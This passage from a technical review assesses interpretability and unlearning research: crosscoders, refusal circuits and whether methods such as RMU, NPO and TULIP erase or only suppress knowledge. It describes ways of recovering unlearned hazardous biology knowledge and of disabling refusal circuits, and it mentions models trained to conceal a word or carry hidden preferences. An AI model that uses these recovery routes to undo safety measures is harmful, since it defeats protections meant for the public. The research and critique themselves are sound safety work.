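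Suppose a latent is active with strength 1 on four texts, and the chat model's activations contain an amount 2 of its vector on each, so that $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 2$. Here are three invented base models:

| Base model | Amount on the four texts | $\beta^{\text{base}}$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the feature | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has it at a quarter of the strength | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
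| Has it at full strength on one text | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The ratio can show whether a feature is absent or only weaker, but not whether it is weaker or active on fewer texts. If the feature is "this request is harmful", a base model in which it is weakly active on every harmful request can get the same score as one in which it is strongly active on a quarter of them. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the feature's activation text by text.

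Minder and colleagues also apply the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the error, which is what the reconstruction leaves out. The feature appears in the reconstruction after decoupling, because another latent supplies it, and in the error after complete shrinkage.

### How many new features survived

The main comparison used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents in each crosscoder. Minder and colleagues repeated it on two Llama models and two further-trained chat or reasoning models. In this table, a latent fails if its ratio is above 0.6.

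| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: failed | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

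The number of latents that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. In the Gemma L1 crosscoder, 1,044 of the 3,176 latents pass at 0.6, but only 201 have ratios below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2. Most of the apparently new features therefore already existed in the base model at a substantial fraction of their later strength. The BatchTopK labels are far more reliable, with 133 of 134 passing in Gemma.

Several of the surviving latents relate to refusal. One activates strongly on "How to build a bomb?" and not at all on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the opposite. When the researchers added either latent's vector to the activations for "How do I make cheese?", the chat model first objected, citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in the other, but then gave some information about making cheese.

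To test whether such latents matter more generally, Minder and colleagues added groups of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ and split them in half by that value. Near the start of the response, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the lower half closed 6%. The dictionary is clearly incomplete, though, because over whole responses the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did.

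Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. So the 133 remaining features might be old ones, even though they are rare or weak in the base model where the chat model uses them.

### Finding small changes

Further training may have added features despite the zeros in the last two rows of the table, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a model-specific one would reduce it by 1.0 in one model only. BatchTopK keeps the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. So the BatchTopK crosscoder may find too few new features, while the L1 crosscoder finds too many.

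Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this bias hides the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations rarely and only a little. Their crosscoder reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share, and adds a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{shared}} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

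Only the non-shared latents can reduce this loss. To make the differences larger, the researchers also run both models on answers that either model generated.

They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which earlier researchers had trained to believe false facts, conceal a word, give harmful advice or acquire a hidden preference. In each case they examined the three most one-sided latents and found some that could produce or weaken the trained behaviour. Ordinary crosscoders yielded no latents with comparable effects, but a simpler method that uses activation differences directly did as well as the new crosscoder.

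Delta-Crosscoder is good at finding what changed but can't by itself establish that a feature is new. If training raises a shared feature from 1 to 1.3, the 0.3 increase also has to go into a non-shared latent. The researchers also run a more informative check, adding the latent's vector to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers could already respond to that direction, and training may only have taught the model to activate it.

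### Crosscoders on unlearned models

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to predict the side effects of unlearning. They applied RMU to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters until accuracy on WMDP fell to about 30%. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on each model before and after unlearning, using general text instead of the forget set. Another language model described the affected latents and assigned them to subjects, and the researchers compared those subjects with the MMLU subjects in which scores had fallen. The predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random choices.

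As unlearning went further, the crosscoder's vectors tended to become shorter. The researchers take this to suggest that features were "progressively suppressed or removed", but vector lengths can't be used to distinguish suppression from removal. The MNEME pipeline includes latent scaling, but its unlearning experiment relied on vector lengths because they seemed to separate the groups of latents well. Latent scaling would have shown more directly whether a feature was absent from the unlearned model's activations or only weaker. Even an absent feature might reappear after a small change to the weights, since RMU trains the model to disturb its own activations on the forget set.

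### Does safety training change earlier layers?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared safety training with other kinds of fine-tuning. Chopra trained copies of an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, each on one of four tasks: refusing harmful requests, mathematics, logical inference or tool use. Chopra then described the activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Gemma. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder for a single model.

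The raw activations barely changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96, but the latents changed much more. The table gives the latents' similarity to the original after 2,000 training examples. It leaves out tool use, which had only 50 examples.

| Training | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Mathematics | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
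| Logical inference | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that safety training affects earlier layers disproportionately. These figures don't support that, since refusal training changed layer 7 slightly less than the other two tasks did, and changed layer 22 most.

The conclusion comes from a different measurement. Chopra split each change in activations into directions and kept the largest ones that together explained 90% of it. Moving the original activations along a direction switches some latents on or off. A direction counts as anomalous if the number it switches is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Refusal training had three anomalous directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Mathematics training had one at layer 7 and two or three at layer 22, depending on dictionary size.

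The count of three may be an artefact of the selection procedure. At layer 7, the largest direction already explained 89.3% of the change from refusal training, so the procedure probably needed only one or two more to reach 90%. With three or fewer directions, none can pass the threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The procedure then selects the top five, which here would be all of them.

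An early change would be compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that late layers write the refusal, since training can change weights well before those layers. The large change at layer 22 doesn't establish that training mainly altered late weights, because the residual stream carries every earlier change forward. One could test this by restoring the original weights up to layer 7 in the refusal-trained copy and counting the remaining refusals. Since this Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, the experiment also can't show what happens when a base model first learns to refuse.

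### Scoring the edges of a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Researchers treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes and draw an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A large model has too many edges to patch one by one, so researchers usually estimate each edge's importance from gradients.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use a method that compares a normal prompt with an altered one, such as a sum in which plus has become minus. If $e$ is the activation that an edge carries and $L$ is the loss, the score is

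$$\left|\,(e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{normal}}) \cdot \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \,\right|.$$

The points $e_1, \dots, e_m$ lie between the two activations, and Wang and colleagues use $m = 5$. If the edge carries 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the slopes average 0.3, the score is 0.6. Averaging several slopes makes the method less likely to miss an edge just because the loss is flat at one point.

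They keep only the 5% of edges with the highest scores as the circuit. To check the circuit, they run it alone and compare its performance with the whole model's. On most of their tasks, the circuit reproduces more than 80% of the model's performance.

### The same circuit, or new edges?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* found that fine-tuning a model on arithmetic problems made it better at entity tracking by improving a circuit it already had. Entity tracking includes tasks such as remembering which of several boxes contains the apple. The circuit could reproduce all of the base model's entity-tracking ability. After fine-tuning, the same circuit still performed the task, and each group of attention heads kept its role.

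Wang and colleagues found larger changes on five mathematical tasks that the pretrained models did badly on. They extracted a circuit from Pythia-1.4B at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and calculated the share of its nodes and edges that changed between consecutive checkpoints. On the three tasks they highlight, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The changes shrank as training went on, and the early layers changed least.

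The two studies may disagree because their models differed in starting ability. A model that already tracks entities can improve by strengthening its existing connections, while one that can barely do a calculation may need new ones. Wang and colleagues make this argument, and it seems plausible.

But edges change more than nodes partly because a node with ten edges could lose nine, gain nine others, and still count as the same node. The measure also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that keeps moving in and out of the top 5% is counted each time.

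### When a stronger edge counts as a new one

The cut-off creates a more serious problem for telling rescaling from addition. Suppose that the top 5% begins at a score of 0.50 before training and at 0.55 afterwards. These scores are invented:

| Edge | Score before | Score after | What happened | How the comparison counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | grew by a third | new |
| B | 0.52 | 0.52 | nothing | lost |
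| C | 0 | 0.50 | appeared from nothing | outside both circuits |
| D | 0.60 | 3.00 | grew fivefold | unchanged |

Edge A counts as an addition because it crossed the cut-off, although it only became stronger. Edge C is new, but the comparison leaves it out. Edge B drops out without changing because the circuit keeps a fixed 5% of edges, so one must leave whenever another enters. The score is an absolute value, so it also misses changes of sign.

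Reporting the signed score of every edge in both models would be better, because a change in circuit membership alone could reflect either rescaling or addition. Edges that only grew stronger would have similar ratios before and after training, while new ones would start near zero.

### Refusal circuits in models without safety training

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in three pretrained models that had not yet received safety training. They gave each MLP neuron an on/off switch and trained the switches while keeping the weights fixed. (A neuron here is one output of one of an MLP's three weight matrices.) The neurons left on form the circuit, which should be as small as possible and produce refusals by itself, while the rest of the model should comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version refused.

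| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Model without circuit | Share of neurons in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0 | 100 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6 | 100 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first column confirms that pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests. Removing the circuits also raised the share of harmful answers on another test, HarmBench, from 33–48% to about 90%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

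The circuit's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the search may have assembled a refusal mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. Llama has about a million of these switches, and training them to produce refusals is itself a form of safety training. Random neurons are not an adequate control for this, because nobody optimized them. A better control would be to run the same search for an arbitrary behaviour that the model never shows. If that search also succeeded, finding a refusal circuit would be much weaker evidence. A network reduced to the circuit's neurons might also refuse harmless requests, which the table doesn't test.

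Yu and colleagues then tracked the circuit while they trained Llama to refuse. They started each search from the circuit at the previous checkpoint and measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 early on to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints, and overlap with the base model's circuit fell to about 0.60. Two circuits of 1,000 neurons each have an overlap of 0.60 if they share 750.

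However, when the researchers ran independent searches on a single checkpoint, the circuits shared only about 410 of their 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 0.26. That is far more than chance would give, so there may be a common core, but two searches can still return very different circuits from an unchanged model. Starting each search from the previous circuit keeps the overlap high, but the search itself may drift a little each time. Repeating the chain of 20 searches on a model that receives no training could measure this drift.

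Yu and colleagues also restricted safety training to the neurons in the base model's circuit. In Llama, this cut harmful answers on HarmBench from about 50% to 5.5%, averaged over four runs. Training the same number of random neurons cut them only to 20.3%. Restricted training helped much less on the harmful prompts in XSTest. Llama still gave harmful answers to 62% of them, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

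Even random neurons can learn a large share of the refusals, so finding a refusal circuit in the base model doesn't prove that ordinary safety training builds on it. A direct test would be to switch off that circuit in the safety-trained model. If the model stopped refusing, training had probably strengthened the old circuit. If it kept refusing, training had added another mechanism for refusal.

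## How unlearning stops a model from recalling knowledge

Training a model to refuse can leave its knowledge intact, but unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge. To say who wrote the Harry Potter books, for example, a model has to recognize the subject, retrieve the author's name and write it out. Breaking any of these steps prevents the correct answer, but if unlearning breaks only the recognition or the writing, the link between the books and their author may still be in the weights.

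*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work to give a rough account of how models recall facts. MLPs retrieve facts in the middle layers, and attention in deeper layers mostly extracts them and passes them on. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) proposes that attention finds a memory through the salient keywords in the prompt, much as a cue helps a person remember.

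### Stored values and their coefficients

An MLP's output is made up of terms $m_i v_i$. Unlearning could alter the value vectors $v_i$, the coefficients $m_i$, or the outputs of attention. Hong and colleagues tested all three in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model, they chose ten well-known concepts, such as Star Wars or diabetes, and trained the model to unlearn them using passages from pretraining data. They used DPO and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text.

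They then restored one kind of component from the original model, five layers at a time, and asked questions about the forgotten concept. If $z$ stands for the logits, their recovery score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}}, z_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}}, z_{\text{original}})},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 0 means that the restoration didn't help, and 1 means that the original logits came back completely. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.8 means that the typical gap in logits shrank by $1 - \sqrt{0.2}$, or 55%.

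| What they restored | Score when the other components could respond | Score with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 | at most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | not tested |

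Attention helped much less when the MLPs could not respond to it, so most of its effect passed through later coefficients.

The score for the value vectors doesn't by itself show that unlearning left them unchanged. Suppose a term originally had $m = 2$ and $v = 3$, so it contributed 6. If unlearning cut $m$ to 0.1 and left $v$ unchanged, restoring $v$ does nothing and restoring $m$ brings back the 6. If unlearning also cut $v$ to 0.3, restoring $v$ still recovers very little, but restoring $m$ gives only 0.6. The high score for the coefficients favours the first case, at least in the last few layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge and did not erase the knowledge itself.

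The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The restored coefficients come from a model that still connects Harry Potter with J. K. Rowling, so restoring them may supply that connection. A value vector in a late layer might simply promote the token "Rowling", and a model never trained on text about the books could have such a vector too. The unlearned model can evidently still produce the answer once something else has retrieved it. Testing whether it can still retrieve the answer itself would require repeating the restoration in a reference model that was never trained on the concept. If that model also scored 0.8, the score would not be evidence of retained knowledge.

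*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same inputs before and after DPO unlearning and extracted one vector per layer from the differences. Correcting for these vectors recovered forgotten knowledge, while control vectors recovered much less. The same few vectors were used for every question, so they are unlikely to have supplied the individual answers, and the unlearned model must have kept most of that information. The pattern also held for gradient ascent and NPO, and the vectors worked to varying degrees in several languages.

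Hong and colleagues also found that unlearning changed the answers to unrelated questions. With each of four methods, the more the answers about the target concept changed during training, the more these other answers changed. The researchers attribute this to the altered retrieval, although damage to stored knowledge could have the same effect. The study is dated and limited, since both models are old and the restoration experiments covered only two methods, neither of which trains directly on the model's internal activations.

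### Which words of the question still matter

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at the other end of the process, the words of the question. Their method, UNPACT, deletes one prompt token at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the contribution of token $x_i$ is

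$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y), \qquad LP(x,y) = \frac1T \sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

If the average log probability of an answer is −0.5 with the full prompt and −2.5 without the word "Scotland", that word contributes 2. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens. UNPACT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or activations.

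Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were trained to forget BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books, or hazardous biology from WMDP. For each question, the researchers checked whether the key tokens after unlearning were similar enough to those before it. On news, the key tokens stayed similar for about 70% of the questions that the models still answered correctly, but for 35% of the forgotten ones. The gap was smaller for the books (50% and 28%) and smaller still for WMDP (24% and 18%). They conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords.

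The comparison has a flaw, because UNPACT computes the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives. When asked what pay rise nurses in Scotland had accepted, for example, one model answered 6.5% before unlearning and 7% afterwards. The tokens that support "7%" may differ from those that support "6.5%", even if "Scotland" still raises the probability of "6.5%" as much as before and "7%" has only become more probable than "6.5%". The change in key tokens could therefore be a result of the changed answer instead of its cause. Computing $C(x_i, \text{"6.5\%"})$ in both models would be better, because it would measure the dependence directly. Key tokens also change for other reasons, as they did on WMDP in about three quarters of the cases where the answer stayed correct.

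Zhang and colleagues next reworded the prompt to emphasize the original key tokens, which recovered 51% of forgotten answers for news, 31% for the books and 54% for WMDP. Sampling several answers to the unchanged prompt recovered 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively. The added wording only repeated words from the question, so it couldn't reveal the answer, and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. For news and books, this is good evidence that unlearning had left some of the links between question and answer in place.

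The WMDP figure is harder to interpret because its questions have four options and the researchers tried several rewordings of each. A model guessing at random would answer correctly at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. Wording can also affect recall for reasons unrelated to keywords. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), a study of what leaks after unlearning, persuasive framing changed recall up to severalfold compared with a direct question.

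### Recoverable and destructive unlearning

When unlearning went too far, UNPACT showed that none of the prompt tokens had much influence any more, and the models produced nonsense whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because the text to be forgotten contains ordinary words as well as names and facts, and the unlearning loss penalizes the model on all of them. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", for example, only the name and "killed" have much to do with the target, but training also disrupts the model's response to "when", "did" and "get". This explanation fits their examples, but they didn't test it by training on the relevant words alone.

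Such a model has lost its dependence on the forgotten topic only because it has lost its dependence on nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore report both a recovery rate, the share of forgotten answers that come back, and a destructive rate, the share of answers that are irrelevant or meaningless. Good unlearning would keep both near zero. They saved each model at five points during training, and no method achieved this. NPO with a penalty for changing other predictions moved from easily recoverable towards destructive as training went on. RMU did less general damage, but its recovery rate was hard to reduce further.

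### Forming an answer and reading it out

Kim and colleagues' grafting experiment helps to separate retrieving a fact from writing it out. As described earlier, a model that had never seen the TOFU authors could complete every answer once it received an intermediate activation from a model that had. Kim and colleagues call the computation up to that layer formation and the rest readout. If $h_k(x)$ is the knowing model's activation at layer $k$, and $R_{k+1:L}$ stands for the remaining layers of the reference model, the boundary for an answer token $t$ is

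$$\ell^*(x) = \min\big\{\ell : R_{k+1:L}(h_k(x)) \text{ ranks } t \text{ first for every } k \ge \ell\big\}.$$

The graft has to work at every later layer too, which excludes lucky successes at a single layer.

The reference model could do the readout even though it lacked the facts, so readout must rely on general ability. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout alone. Their result also weakens the case for drawing strong conclusions from Hong and colleagues' late-layer restoration, because late layers can output an answer that the model could not have retrieved. However, the grafted activations came from a model before unlearning, so they show where answers form but not what an unlearned model still retains.

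TULIP, the unlearning method that Kim and colleagues built on this idea, estimates the boundary separately for each input. A reference model usually isn't available, so they use the logit lens and take the earliest layer from which the forgotten token always ranks first. If $h$ is the normalized activation there and $w_t$ the token's unembedding vector, training reduces

$$\left(\frac{h \cdot w_t}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert w_t \rVert}\right)^2,$$

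which is zero when the activation is perpendicular to the token's vector. Another term keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

In a test of making Llama-3.1-8B forget 5% of the TOFU authors, TULIP scored 0.89 for forget quality, compared with 0.24 for NPO, 0.14 for RMU and 0.00 for gradient difference. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model's outputs and the reference model's. A high value means the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that the two are the same. In one example, the models were asked to name a geology author born in Karachi. The correct answer was Hina Ameen, but the reference model and the TULIP model both answered Anaya Jehangir. The RMU and gradient difference models still gave the real name or something very close to it.

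The choice of layer seems to matter. In a single run, applying the loss before or after the estimated boundary worked less well, perhaps because later layers could rebuild the answer in the first case and the loss interfered with readout in the second. Moving other methods to TULIP's layers also improved them, with RMU's forget quality rising from 0.09 to 0.39, again in one run.

These results don't show that TULIP removes a fact. Its loss makes the answer hard to read along one direction at one layer, but Lee and colleagues' patching results showed that later layers can sometimes use information that the logit lens misses. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30 and barely affected its general performance. Rounding can't add facts about invented authors, so if forget quality fell because the model started giving the answers again, the facts were still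 in the weights. But the drop might have another cause, because the same rounding raised RMU's score from 0.14 to 0.35.

### Detecting knowledge without asking for it

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to tell from activations alone whether a model still knows a concept. For each question $q_i$ about the concept, they write $K$ versions $a_i^{(k)}$ with the identifying names replaced, and compute

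$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K h(a_i^{(k)}),$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens. The subtraction should cancel grammar and phrasing and leave whatever the names add. If the model knows the concept, the researchers expect these differences to point in similar directions across questions. If the names mean nothing to it, the directions should scatter.

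To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each and scale the averages to length 1. For the resulting directions $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$, one of their scores is

$$1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{a \ne b}\,(d_a \cdot d_b)^2.$$

Scatter is 0 if all the directions lie along one line and 1 if they are all perpendicular. In ten instruction-tuned models, questions about TOFU's invented authors always gave more scatter than questions about Harry Potter, by 0.69 on average.

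Some of that gap may come from the range of subjects in the questions rather than from what the model knows. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, and the same names recur. TOFU has about 20 questions per author, so a sample of 100 covers at least five unrelated people. Their names could push the activations in different directions even if the model knew all the authors. Using Star Wars as the known concept gave a similar result, but Star Wars is also a single fictional world. A fairer test would compare several real authors with the same number of invented ones.

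Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three concepts. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B eliminated all measured overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, but the geometry of the activations hardly changed. RMU changed the geometry more but didn't make the concept look unknown. These results are consistent with suppression, particularly for gradient ascent.

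The geometry poorly predicted how much knowledge other tests could recover. The researchers measured recovery in four ways and calculated rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. When recovery relied on examples in the prompt, more scatter was associated with less recovery (−0.51), but this method recovered almost nothing after any unlearning method, so the models being compared hardly differed. With optimized prompts and with changes to activations, related measures of scatter were associated with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48). A test of whether the model had seen particular text showed no reliable correlation.

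Gradient ascent was the only method that consistently kept recovery through activation changes near chance in all three models, including Llama-3-8B, whose geometry it had left almost intact. This is a counterexample to the paper's view that intact geometry is a strong signal that recovery will succeed. The paper recommends the measure as a screening step that takes little compute. Because the measure's meaning changes with the kind of recovery, it can't establish that the knowledge is gone, though it can still show that unlearning altered something inside the model.

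### Comparing methods layer by layer

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three methods on Zephyr-7B, using hazardous biology questions from WMDP. They read an answer from every layer with the logit lens and ran tests that changed the prompt or the activations. The table shows accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 25.

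| Model | Normal answers | Best layer, read with the logit lens | Best result in other tests that left the weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 66.2 | not applicable |
| DPO | 27.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 46.0 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 64.7 |

Models unlearned with DPO and RMU answer almost equally badly, but they differ internally. After DPO, the logit lens can still read the correct answer at some layer for many of the questions the model gets wrong, so DPO must act partly on the step that turns that answer into output. After RMU, the logit lens finds almost no correct answers at any layer. Yet RMU is the only method whose effect the other tests completely reversed.

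Of the unlearning methods tested, NPO left the least knowledge to recover. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper unlearning, but NPO also lowered general accuracy on MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. Some of the hazardous knowledge may have failed to come back because NPO damaged the model in general. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect measure of danger, since some of the prompts that restored the RMU model's accuracy still left it unable to hold a sensible conversation.

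The methods rank differently on different material. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt tests, RMU had the lowest recovery rates on news (10%) and books (14%), but its 63% on WMDP was among the highest. RMU was designed for WMDP, where it has to suppress a whole field of knowledge.

The comparison between methods also depends on how well the researchers tuned each one. Kim and colleagues, using the same Zephyr model, report accuracies on the biology questions of 37.0% for TULIP, 45.2% for RMU and 50.2% for NPO. But the publicly released RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored lower on those questions, at 29.9%, and higher on MMLU than the TULIP model (57.1% against 52.8%). The two studies' scores for the model before unlearning are within a point of each other, so different test conditions probably don't explain much of the gap. TULIP's advantage over RMU on hazardous biology may therefore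 come from comparing it with a weak version of RMU.

TULIP's effect generalizes to WMDP test questions, which differ from the documents used for unlearning. Kim and colleagues also take this as evidence that TULIP removes the underlying knowledge, but suppression triggered by the topic would generalize to new questions too.

### Do scrambled representations amount to removal?

RMU's push towards a random vector destroys information only if it makes different inputs indistinguishable. Suppose that one question produces the activation $(1, 0)$ and another $(0, 1)$, and later layers use the difference to give different answers. If unlearning adds $(10, 10)$ to both, they become $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$. Their cosine similarity is now above 0.99, and the later layers may produce gibberish because they have never received such activations before. But no information is lost, because subtracting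 $(10, 10)$ restores the originals. If unlearning instead turned both activations into exactly $(10, 10)$, no later layer could use that activation alone to distinguish the questions.

Samanta and colleagues describe a loss of this second kind in their small network, where features A and B point in opposite directions. An input with A at strength 0.3 and no B gives the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, because B cancels half of A's contribution, so no decoder can recover B correctly for both inputs.

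RMU's result in the last column of the table is what we would expect if its scrambling resembles the added offset. Accuracy returned to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, after a change that was not tailored to individual questions and so couldn't have supplied the answers. RMU therefore produced suppression in this model, as the term is used here. It also added a dependence on the input's topic. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as introducing noise once the model detects hazardous content, so the model must still recognize the topic for its processing to be disrupted. A model never trained on material about dangerous pathogens would not be expected to respond this way.

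A scrambled model may still be safer than the original if its users can't access its activations or weights. Even then, the protection is limited, since changing only the prompt raised RMU's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Removing one direction cleanly, without scrambling, is difficult when the unwanted knowledge shares directions with knowledge worth keeping. Samanta and colleagues prove a limit for linear edits. If two features have directions with cosine similarity $\rho$, any linear map that erases one and preserves the other must amplify some activations by at least

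$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ this is 1.15, which does little harm. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 2.3, so errors and unrelated signals can more than double, and at $\rho = 1$ no such map exists. Hazardous and ordinary microbiology probably overlap in many directions. The limit doesn't apply to nonlinear edits, but the ReLU in the same small network was also a nonlinear edit, and it hid the feature without erasing it.

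Even if unlearning made every hazardous question produce the same activation at one layer, that would not remove the knowledge from the weights. Earlier layers might still retrieve the answer, and later layers might still be able to output it.

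## Whether forgotten knowledge returns with further training, and what prevents it

Further training can bring back knowledge that a model still stores but no longer shows in its outputs. But if the training data contain the missing facts, a model that had lost them will also learn them again. A test must therefore keep the tested facts out of the training data, or compare the unlearned model with one that had never learned them before.

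### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned facts remain in the weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They took facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the birth years of unrelated people, and split them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The developer unlearns both sets, then the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Since the facts in $T$ don't reveal those in $V$, accuracy on $V$ well above guessing means the answers must still have been in the weights. The attack works when unlearning hides all the facts in a similar way, because undoing this for $T$ also undoes it for $V$.

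The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone if the unlearned weights tell us nothing about the answer:

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, perfect unlearning would leave the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

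To score an unlearning method, Deeb and Roger compute

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

In a made-up example, the original model scores 70% on $V$ after retraining. Unlearning cuts the score to 30%, but retraining on $T$ raises it to 63%. The recovery rate is 63/70 = 0.90.

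The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. In each run, the attacker retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning lowered accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method. More aggressive unlearning did little more to prevent recovery. On the historical dates, even when RMU lowered accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining restored much of the forgotten material.

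These rates slightly overstate how much knowledge came back. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, which in the example would count as a recovery rate of 0.36. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the example's recovery rate is (63 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 0.84 instead of 0.90. The methods still do poorly after this correction, but it changes low rates a lot.

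### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, which corresponds to a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly. The test therefore found almost no trace of the birth years after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers.

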